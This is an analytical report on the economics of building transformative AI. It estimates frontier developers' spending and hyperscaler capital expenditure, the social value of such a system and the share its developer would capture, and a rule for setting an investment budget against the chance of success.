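# How much a private developer would invest in transformative AI, and how state funding changes the sum

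## What is being bought, who pays and how much is spent now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A small number of companies are trying to build it, mostly with private money. In this report, a developer is a company that builds frontier AI systems, either independently or as part of a larger technology company. A developer's earlier systems may earn well, and a far more capable one may be possible at several times the cost of the last. Its board has to decide how much to invest, knowing that rivals are pursuing the same goal and that the investment may produce nothing.

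Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026), which draws on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Anthropic also expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the $448 billion is about $105 billion a year, or about one and a half times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The plan therefore depends on fast growth, as Anthropic acknowledges in the filing.

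### Four different amounts

Published figures for the cost of AI range from a few hundred million dollars to more than a trillion, mostly because they measure different things.

A training run is the single large computation that produces a model. Project spending is everything a developer spends to produce a system, including the final training run, experiments, staff, data and computers. A developer's yearly budget covers all its projects, plus the cost of serving customers and running the company. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, which also serve customers and other businesses. Most AI capex comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

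Anthropic's $895 billion is a total of commitments that fall due over many years, not any of these. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big companies' accounts, lists a similar total for Google, which had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Comparing either total with one year's spending makes that spending look small.

The board's question concerns project spending. Developers seldom publish that number, so an outsider has to work towards it from the other three.

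### Depreciation and present value

Depreciation spreads the price of a long-lived asset over the years it is used. Google estimates that its servers and networking equipment last six years and its data centres seven to forty. Present value is what future money is worth today, given that money in hand could earn a return elsewhere. If that return is r a year, a sum F that arrives in t years is worth F ÷ (1 + r)^t now.

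Suppose a developer buys a cluster of chips for $6 billion and expects to use it for six years. Spread evenly, the depreciation is $1 billion a year, so a training run that uses the whole cluster for three months is charged $250 million. When deciding whether to buy the cluster, the board also has to account for how long the money takes to come back. If the cluster brought in $1 billion at the end of each year, after running costs, the six payments would add up to the purchase price. But if the developer requires a 10 percent annual return, those payments are worth only $4.36 billion at the time of purchase, and the investment loses money. The cluster would have to bring in about $1.38 billion a year to earn the required return.

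The example also shows that a company with $250 million may not be able to afford a run that "costs" $250 million, because somebody must first raise the $6 billion for the cluster. Real clusters are larger still. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, says a typical AI data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

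### The training run and the project around it

The standard public estimates of what a frontier training run costs are based on Epoch AI's database, *Data on AI Models*. It puts the most advanced runs at hundreds of millions of dollars each, assigning each run a share of the cluster's cost in proportion to how long the run takes, as in the example above. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the cost of the most expensive run in that database at each date. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These figures cover only hardware and energy.

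Staff add substantially to the cost of developing a model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and for Google's Gemini, while energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the total. The paper also found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 percent interval 2.0 to 3.1). At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

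Tenfold growth since GPT-4 is slower than that trend, which would have given closer to eighteenfold. Growth may have slowed, or the most expensive runs may be missing from the data, since companies now publish little about their closed models and Epoch AI has limited data on them after early 2025. Because of this possible gap, "hundreds of millions" is best read as a minimum.

The final training run is also a small part of the project. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development, about $5 billion, with the cost of the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. They counted releases from a window one quarter later than the spending, because a developer pays for a model's computing some months before the model comes out. The final runs cost about $500 million,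 or 9.6 percent of the spending. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu repeated the estimate for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing bills when they listed in Hong Kong. They calculated the cost of each final run by dividing the number of operations needed for training by the number a chip performs per hour in practice, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million bill and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million bill. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but a developer that budgets only for the final run would need roughly four to ten times as much for computing, before paying any staff.

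### What a developer spends in a year

Yearly budgets have grown faster than any of the training-run estimates. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.945 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts that at almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

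Net losses are a poor substitute for these numbers. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $40 billion of costs and charges. Compute accounts for only a quarter of that, although Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

The budgets allow a rough check on the training-run estimate. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's $16 billion, or about $6.5 billion, so its $4.1 billion of training took around 60 percent of its compute spending. If that share still holds at $40 billion a year, and final runs take a tenth of development compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would be spending about $2.4 billion a year on final runs, across several models. Both ratios are old and one comes from another company, but a single run costing $1 billion in 2026 would not be surprising.

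### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

The largest widely quoted total comes from TrendForce, a market-research firm. On 14 October 2026 it forecast that nine cloud companies would spend $957 billion on capex in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. In May, TrendForce had forecast that the same companies would spend $830 billion in 2026 (*North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026).

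The most often repeated figure for the largest US companies' planned capital spending in 2026 is $745 billion. The Financial Times calculated it on 31 July 2026 by adding up the plans of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to a summary in Chinese, 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026). The four companies give investors a forecast each quarter, and $745 billion was the top of their combined July range. By 30 October the range had fallen to $720–740 billion, because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion over late deliveries of outside capacity. Fitzgerald breaks this down as $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend about $205 billion more in the last quarter to reach the bottom of the range. They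 spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, so the forecast looks safe. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that it is nearly three times their level of two years earlier.

Other forecasts cover different companies, or all data centres worldwide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends a trend in hyperscaler spending. The projection for the first quarter of 2026 was $155.1 billion, close to the $156.1 billion the companies spent. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also forecasts hyperscaler spending. The research firm Dell'Oro uses the widest measure, which IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) summarises.

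| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, added up by Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion (Fitzgerald's own guess) |
| Epoch AI | Hyperscalers | $770 billion | over $1 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Hyperscalers | not given | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, via EconoTimes | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
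| Dell'Oro, via IEEE ComSoc | Data centres worldwide | over $1 trillion | not given |

Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with about 3 percent of US GDP. By that ratio, the four companies' spending in 2026 is about 2.2 percent of GDP, a larger share than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took in its peak year. The percentage only shows the size of the spending, because the companies also build abroad and buy imported equipment.

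### How much of it goes into developing models

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter, about 65 percent, and the rest went to its other businesses, including warehouses. TrendForce expects worldwide AI server sales to reach about $479 billion in 2026, half of what the nine companies will spend. Other firms buy AI servers too, so the nine companies' share of those purchases should be less than half of their spending. Much of the rest goes to buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers.

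Higher prices account for part of the growth. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory chips at 47 percent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The 2027 share is hard to take literally, because applying it to the capex forecast of the time gives over $900 billion for memory, in a year when TrendForce expects worldwide server sales of about $1.1 trillion. Even so, it is clear enough that, with prices rising, doubling capex buys much less than double the computing power.

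Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's compute went to its cloud business. In mid-2025 Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, but it has since shifted towards frontier AI.

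Developers also use much of their compute to answer customers' requests. If all five used around 60 percent of theirs for training, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2025, less than 30 percent of the world's AI compute was going into developing frontier models. That share is probably rising, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Even so, $740 billion is several times the amount being spent on trying to build transformative AI.

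### Who pays

Hyperscalers pay for most of the machines. Google and Meta use many of theirs in-house, while independent laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. Laboratories sometimes rent from direct rivals. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity belonging to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The rent that laboratories pay hyperscalers is for machines the hyperscalers have already counted as capex, so adding OpenAI's $50 billion to the four companies' $740 billion would count much of the same hardware twice.

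Investors, who buy shares, and lenders fund the laboratories. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Outside money also funds some of the hyperscalers' projects. Meta owns 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. Meta's capex excludes the other 80 percent, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether it includes Meta's own 20 percent.

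States pay too. I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* reports that in October 2025 TrendForce named sovereign cloud projects among the sources of demand for AI servers. Governments promote these projects to keep computing under national control. The totals for the big cloud companies exclude them, except where a government rents from one of those companies.

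## The prize: the value created and the share the developer keeps

The prize is the present value of what a developer would gain from success. It equals the social value of the system multiplied by the captured share. The social value is the total gain to everyone, including users, workers and rivals. The captured share is the fraction of that value the developer keeps as profit, before subtracting development costs. If a system is worth $100 trillion to the world and its developer keeps 1 percent, the prize is $1 trillion. The running example from here on is a $1 trillion prize.

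### Estimating the social value

The definition of transformative AI gives a first estimate of the value created. World output is about $120 trillion a year and grows by about 3 percent a year. The industrial revolution at least doubled growth in the countries it reached, so suppose that AI doubled world growth to 6 percent for ten years. In the tenth year, the extra output would be $120 trillion × (1.06^10 − 1.03^10), or $54 trillion. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the extra output of all ten years is worth $142 trillion today. Some of that would have to pay for the factories and power stations needed to produce it, but the figure also excludes any extra output after year ten. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers 5 to 58 percentage points of additional growth by 2030 from the spending of five US technology companies. On US GDP of about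 $31.5 trillion, that is between $1.6 trillion and $18 trillion a year.

Adding up wages gives a second estimate. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) used language models to classify 23,850 work tasks by the judgement, physical action and legal permission each one needs. It found that 40.2 percent of US working time goes on tasks that are within current AI's reasoning ability, need no physical action and face no professional or legal barrier. The test was whether AI could at least halve the time a worker spends on a task. These tasks make up a larger share of wages than of time, because the lowest-paid occupations are the least exposed to AI (Penn Wharton Budget Model, *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*). A calculation posted online in 2026, which also includes tasks that need a little physical work, puts the share at 59 percent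 of US wages, or $8.46 trillion a year. Halving the time spent on this work would free $4.2 trillion a year in the United States. Scaling up by GDP gives about $16 trillion worldwide, which is probably too high because poorer countries have more manual work.

The estimate depends heavily on which work is counted. Fortune (2025) reported an MIT estimate of only $1.2 trillion, or 11.7 percent of wages, for the work AI could already do at a reasonable cost.

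A more capable system could do far more work than people do now, and current wages would then be a poor guide to its value. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines a $30,000 chip running software as good as a skilled professional. At $100 an hour, it would repay its price in 300 hours and do nearly $900,000 of work in a full year of 8,760 hours. Ten million such chips would do almost $9 trillion of work a year at that rate, but wages would fall. Shulman gives the example of arithmetic, which people once did for a living. Machines now do billions of times as much of it, but their work isn't worth billions of times those people's pay, because other inputs didn't grow as fast. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same argument about labour in general, that each new worker adds less if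 workers multiply faster than the equipment they use.

A third estimate of the value created comes from faster research. The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on research and development. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues (1977) studied 17 industrial innovations and found a median social rate of return of 56 percent. If AI doubled the amount of research, and the extra research earned the same return, each year of extra research would add about $1.7 trillion to annual output. Ten years would add about $17 trillion. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers tend to pursue the best ideas first and Mansfield's sample contained only innovations that had reached the market.

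| Method | Main assumption | Extra value in a year |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Growth doubles for ten years | $54 trillion in year ten |
| Wages | AI halves the time spent on work that earns 59 percent of wages | $4.2 trillion in the US, perhaps $16 trillion worldwide |
| Research | Research effort doubles for ten years | $17 trillion in year ten |

The wage and research estimates each cover part of what the first estimate covers, so adding them to it would count that value twice. Together they come to about $33 trillion, compared with $54 trillion for the first. A system that halved the time spent on most desk work and doubled the world's research still might not double growth.

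All three sums measure what the world gains from having the technology at all. If a rival would have built the same system a year later, one developer's success only gives the world the technology a year sooner. The developer's profit could still be very large, because it comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival.

### What innovators have kept in the past

The best-known estimate of the captured share comes from the economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are what innovators earn above a normal return on their capital. Nordhaus used data on US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to study how prices and profits changed when productivity rose. The more closely prices follow costs down, the less of the gain innovators keep, and he found that prices fell almost as fast as costs. Innovators kept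 about 7 percent of the gain at first, and competitors eroded that by about 20 percent a year. Over the whole life of an innovation, innovators kept about 2.2 percent of its social value.

A short formula connects these numbers. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount every year, the innovator starts with a share a of it, that share erodes at a rate λ, and the discount rate is r. The share of the total present value that the innovator keeps is then

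a × r ÷ (r + λ).

With a at 7 percent, λ at 20 percent and r at 9 percent, the developer keeps 2.2 percent of the value. A developer that started with a third of the value and lost its share at the same rate would keep 10 percent. If rivals eroded that share at 100 percent a year, it would keep less than 3 percent, so a developer with a large initial share can still keep little of the value if its lead is short.

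Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, including many small improvements that anyone could copy. The developer of an individual innovation can capture a much larger share. In Mansfield's sample, the median private rate of return was 25 percent, a little under half of the social return. If private and social benefits arrived on the same schedule, developers would have captured around 45 percent of the value, before development costs.

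### What raises the share

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that each query costs little once a developer has paid for a frontier AI model and its infrastructure, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Few companies can afford the upfront cost, and larger models tend to perform better, so the biggest developers attract the most customers and can pay for the next model.

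The number of rivals matters most when it is small. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses Cournot competition, a standard benchmark in which equal firms each choose how much to sell and their pricing power is proportional to one divided by the number of firms. Pricing power falls by two-thirds of the monopoly level when the number of firms rises from one to three, but by only 6 percent of that level when it rises from ten to twenty-five. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so the entry or failure of one could greatly change the share of value a developer keeps.

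A lead can also reinforce itself. Customers who have built their software around one model are reluctant to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sells to a business in one period and faces a new competitor in the next. If the business can carry its experience over to the new model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer. AI that speeds up AI research would be a much stronger advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees building such AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

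Finally, a developer could use its best system in-house instead of selling it. If it used the system to design a drug, it would earn the profit on the drug rather than a fee for the computing, and competitors would have no access to the system's outputs. But one company can't enter every industry at once, and most industries require equipment, licences and customers that an AI developer doesn't have.

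### What lowers the share

Developers usually charge per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price of its middle model by 20 percent, making it cheaper than Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It did not change its flagship's price, but raised the price of the faster version, as IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026) reports.

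A developer can evidently charge a premium for the best model, but not for long. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, and about six weeks later it released Opus 5 at $25. *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) reports that the two were within 0.5 percent of each other on Anthropic's own coding tests, although Woolf found that users' opinions of Opus 5 were more mixed. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes how both companies released cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other in September.

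Much of this pressure comes from open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. In spring 2026 DeepSeek's regular price for V4 Pro was $3.48 per million output tokens, temporarily discounted to $0.87, according to figures in the discussion of *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. Anthropic was charging $25 for Opus 4.7. Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that one small open model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks at a thirtieth of the input price. Selected benchmarks overstate the smaller model's ability, and companies with hard or valuable tasks have kept paying for the best models. But open models are a cheap alternative for easier tasks, and each new release widens the range of tasks they can handle.

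Rivals can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier still pays for its own training run but can skip many of the experiments that led to the original, which saves much of the development cost. Any customer who buys access to a model could copy it this way, so a developer that sells widely shortens its own lead.

Taxes on profit reduce what the developer keeps. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* points out that larger AI profits make it easier to pay for sharing the gains. Concentration therefore makes taxing those profits more tempting. Regulations such as price controls or a duty to give rivals access would also lower the developer's share, while a ban on open-weight models would raise it.

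Competition also weakens the reward for a better system. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that choose how capable to make their systems, then set prices. Revenue can grow more slowly with capability than it would under a monopoly, because customers get part of the value of each improvement through lower prices.

The clearest accounts for a single generation of models are those for GPT-5. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI took in $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its flagship and spent $4 billion on computing to serve users, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 would have needed about ten months at the same rate to recover that spending. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Some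 of the research will help later models, so this comparison is harsh on GPT-5, but it shows how quickly λ can reduce a developer's earnings.

Margins have held up better than prices because the cost of running a model falls too. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44 percent, compared with about 30 percent for OpenAI in the GPT-5 period. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives a projected operating profit of $559 million for that quarter, which is roughly 5 percent of revenue after other operating costs.

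### How much AI must save its users

The 2026 calculation that put AI's reach at $8.46 trillion of wages also works backwards from hyperscalers' current spending to the amount of money AI would have to save its users for the investment to pay off.

Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. The total is $2.45 trillion. The equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, which leaves $1.67 trillion at the end of 2027. (A check gives $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion, depending on how much value new equipment loses in its first year.) To break even, the hardware must earn enough after running costs to replace what wears out, which is 25 percent of $1.67 trillion, or $417 billion a year. If investors also want a 15 percent return,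 it must earn $667 billion a year.

Dividing those amounts by the share of the savings that AI vendors keep gives the savings that users must make:

| Share of savings that vendors keep | Savings needed to break even | Savings needed for a 15 percent return | The latter as a share of the $8.46 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $0.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 16 percent |
| One-third | $1.3 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 24 percent |
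| 10 percent | $4.2 trillion | $6.7 trillion | 79 percent |
| 2.2 percent | $19 trillion | $30 trillion | 358 percent |

A saving of 24 percent on that work equals about 14 percent of all US wages. Companies are still far from saving that much. In a survey of financial executives by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks, described in the *AI Survey Appendix*, the average firm credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0 percent in 2026.

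These inputs make the target look harder to reach than it is. The $2.45 trillion includes warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and the five companies were already spending about $150 billion a year before the boom. Subtracting that baseline would lower total spending by about a quarter. The 2027 figure is an estimate, since none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year. Most importantly, the calculation counts savings only on US wages, while hyperscalers sell worldwide and also use AI to sell advertising. Assuming slower depreciation and an 8 percent return would lower the $667 billion to about $500 billion.

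### Why 2.2 percent does not belong in the table

Nordhaus measured only profit above a normal return on capital, but the last row uses his figure as if it were the vendors' share of savings. On that basis the investment could never pay, because users would have to save nearly as much as the entire US economy produces. But the $667 billion is mostly the ordinary cost of owning the hardware, which Nordhaus would have subtracted before calculating the captured share.

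If competition let vendors charge only enough to cover their running costs, depreciation and the 15 percent return that investors require, their profit in Nordhaus's sense and their captured share would both be zero, but investors would still get the return they required. A low captured share therefore doesn't show that the investment will fail. If the normal return were 8 percent instead, the other 7 percentage points would count as extra profit, about $117 billion a year. For that to be 2.2 percent of the social value, the social value would have to be $5.3 trillion a year after costs, which is less than a fifth of $30 trillion.

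Rough current figures suggest that vendors keep a much larger share of the savings. If US companies do get 3 percent more from their workers in 2026, the gain is worth about $430 billion on a wage bill of some $14 trillion. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year in July, nearly a quarter of that gain. With a gross margin of 44 percent, the two developers would keep about a tenth of the gain before development costs. The true share is probably lower, because the revenue includes sales outside the US and to consumers, whose benefits the survey doesn't count.

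### How high or low the share could go

The developer might keep a much higher share if its system could do most of the work of improving itself. The first developer with such a system would pull further ahead each month, so λ would be small or even negative for a while. It could keep the best version in-house and sell a weaker one, leaving rivals little to copy. Customers would compare the system's price with a professional's salary rather than the cost of electricity, so the developer could charge half of what they save and still win their business. With a at 50 percent and λ at 5 percent, the developer would keep 32 percent of the social value.

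Investors are already paying for part of this case. In mid-2026 they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, close to the $1 trillion of the running example. PitchBook calculates that this valuation requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. With margins below 35 percent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. If chips and power were scarce, their owners could also raise prices enough to take much of the developer's profit, and governments might not let a single company keep a third of so large a gain.

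There is already evidence for a share near zero. Frontier models lose their lead within months, open-weight models sell for a fraction of the price, and both leading US developers are cutting prices. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that this price war will stop AI companies from recovering their costs, and that the productivity gains will also disappoint. The first claim could be right even if the second, which concerns the social value, is wrong. In the 1990s investors in fibre-optic cable were right about the internet, but they built so much capacity that competition wiped out their profits. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that shareholders will insist on wider margins once the laboratories go public, but a laboratory can't charge more than its customers would pay a competitor.

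Even a short lead could be worth a lot if customers adopted the system at once. In the first year of doubled growth, the world would produce an extra $3.6 trillion. A developer that kept a fifth of that and then lost its whole advantage would collect about $700 billion, or half a percent of the ten-year gain. If most customers took longer to adopt the system than rivals took to match it, the developer would collect almost nothing.

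## The budget: weighing the prize against cost and the chance of success

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report forecasting when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra assumed that spending on computation would level off at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. A commenter objected that multinational companies depend more on the world economy than on any one country's, which could raise the limit about fourfold. Cotra had considered using world output, but thought it called for a smaller percentage because coordination across the world is weaker. Cotra also suggested a more detailed method, in which one would estimate the surplus a transformative model would create, the share its developer would capture and the size of the leading firm over time, then calculate how much a rational firm should be willing to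 invest.

The commenter expected some real firms to spend more than that amount, because money from an "altruism" or "exploration" budget doesn't have to pay back on schedule. Cotra guessed that firms would spend less, since the profits could be unprecedented and firms might not be able to raise enough capital.

Cotra's three quantities cover the value of success and the firm's means. The budget also depends on how much each extra dollar improves the chance of succeeding.

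### The investment rule

A developer should keep adding to its budget as long as the next dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. Expected winnings are the prize multiplied by the chance of getting it. With a $1 trillion prize, each percentage point of chance is worth $10 billion, so the developer should buy the next point if it costs $4 billion but not if it costs $15 billion.

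In symbols, let R be the prize, I the spending and p(I) the chance of success at that spending. The developer chooses I to make p(I) × R − I as large as possible. At the best budget,

p′(I) × R = 1,

where p′(I) is the increase in the chance of success from one more dollar. The break-even ceiling is higher. It is the spending at which p(I) × R − I has fallen to zero, so that the developer does no better on average than if it had stayed out.

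If the budget is above the best level but below the ceiling, the project as a whole is still worth more than it costs, but the last dollars spent lose money. A board that checks only whether the project is worth its total cost can therefore approve far too large a budget.

### The running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system has a social value of $20 trillion and its developer would capture 5 percent, so the prize R is $1 trillion. The chance of success is

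p(I) = 1 − exp(−I/K), with K = $200 billion.

K measures how hard the task is. Spending $200 billion gives a 63 percent chance of success, and each further $200 billion cuts the remaining chance of failure by 63 percent. The first percentage point costs about $2 billion, but the next point costs $10 billion when the chance of success is already 80 percent, and $40 billion when it is 95 percent.

Each percentage point of success is worth $10 billion, so the developer should stop spending when its chance of success reaches 80 percent. The best budget is K × ln(R/K), or about $322 billion. Subtracting this from the expected prize of $800 billion leaves an expected gain of $478 billion. The developer would break even at a budget of about $993 billion, about three times the best budget.

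| Case | Prize | Best budget | Chance of success | Expected gain | Break-even ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent share | $1 trillion | $322 billion | 80 percent | $478 billion | $993 billion |
| 10 percent share | $2 trillion | $461 billion | 90 percent | $1.34 trillion | just under $2 trillion |
| 2.2 percent share | $440 billion | $158 billion | 55 percent | $82 billion | $371 billion |
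| 1 percent share | $200 billion | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| 5 percent share, K = $400 billion | $1 trillion | $367 billion | 60 percent | $234 billion | $893 billion |

Doubling the prize adds only $139 billion to the best budget, because the developer is already likely to succeed and raising the chance further is expensive. The share of the value that the developer captures matters most when it is small. At Nordhaus's average of 2.2 percent, the developer should spend half as much as at 5 percent. At 1 percent, each added percentage point in the chance of success is worth $2 billion to the developer. Even the first point costs that much, so the developer should spend nothing, although the system would be worth $20 trillion to the world. Someone who counted the whole $20 trillion would spend $921 billion, which is one argument for public funding.

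Making the task harder by doubling K raises the best budget slightly, because the developer has to pay more for any given chance of success. Beyond a certain difficulty, the developer should start to give up and spend less. With a $1 trillion prize and a curve of this shape, the best budget never exceeds $368 billion, whatever the value of K.

The curve is optimistic in that enough money makes success almost certain. A 50 percent chance that the approach could never work would in effect halve the prize and reduce the best budget to $183 billion.

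### If success has a fixed cost

Suppose instead that the system costs a fixed amount, and that spending any less achieves nothing. A developer who knows the cost would spend exactly that amount if it is less than the prize, and otherwise nothing. With a $1 trillion prize, the developer would budget $900 billion if the system costs $900 billion, but nothing if it costs $1.1 trillion. Doubling the prize would leave the budget unchanged in the first case and raise it from zero to $1.1 trillion in the second.

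The developer usually would not know the cost of success. Suppose it is equally likely to be $100 billion or $800 billion, and the prize is worth $1 trillion. Spending $100 billion gives a 50% chance of success and an expected gain of $400 billion after costs. Spending $800 billion guarantees success but gains only $200 billion, because the extra $700 billion raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is worth $500 billion. The developer should choose the smaller budget unless the prize is more than $1.4 trillion. Near that threshold, a small change in the board's estimate of the prize could change spending by $700 billion.

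The smooth curve in the running example also fits a cost that is fixed but unknown. If the possible costs average $200 billion and become less likely at the right rate as they get larger, the chance that a given budget is enough follows the same formula. The two models therefore differ in practice only in how well the developer knows the cost.

### What more training compute buys

Nobody has measured p(I) for transformative AI. The closest evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), increasing training compute tenfold tends to improve performance predictably, and this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But each tenfold step costs about ten times as much as the one before.

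*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If chips and algorithms stayed the same, a developer whose $1 billion training run produced a model with a 2 percent error rate would have to spend about $90 billion to reach 1 percent.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on the customer. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and has little reason to pay for a better model once the code is nearly always right. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task. If a task consists of many independent steps that must all succeed, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task the model can finish, and there is no natural limit to that. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the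 Earth*, had argued that diminishing returns would eventually leave the biggest spenders with little advantage. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of them, now expect this only where performance has an upper limit that matters to users, as in chess, where a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

Spending on research as a whole has brought better returns than the 90-fold figure suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. A doubling of compute went with about a doubling of task length, partly because developers also use compute for experiments that improve their algorithms.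 In the paper's forecasting model, if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would also grow half as fast. This assumes that compute rather than researchers limits progress, which rules out a burst of progress from AI doing the research itself.

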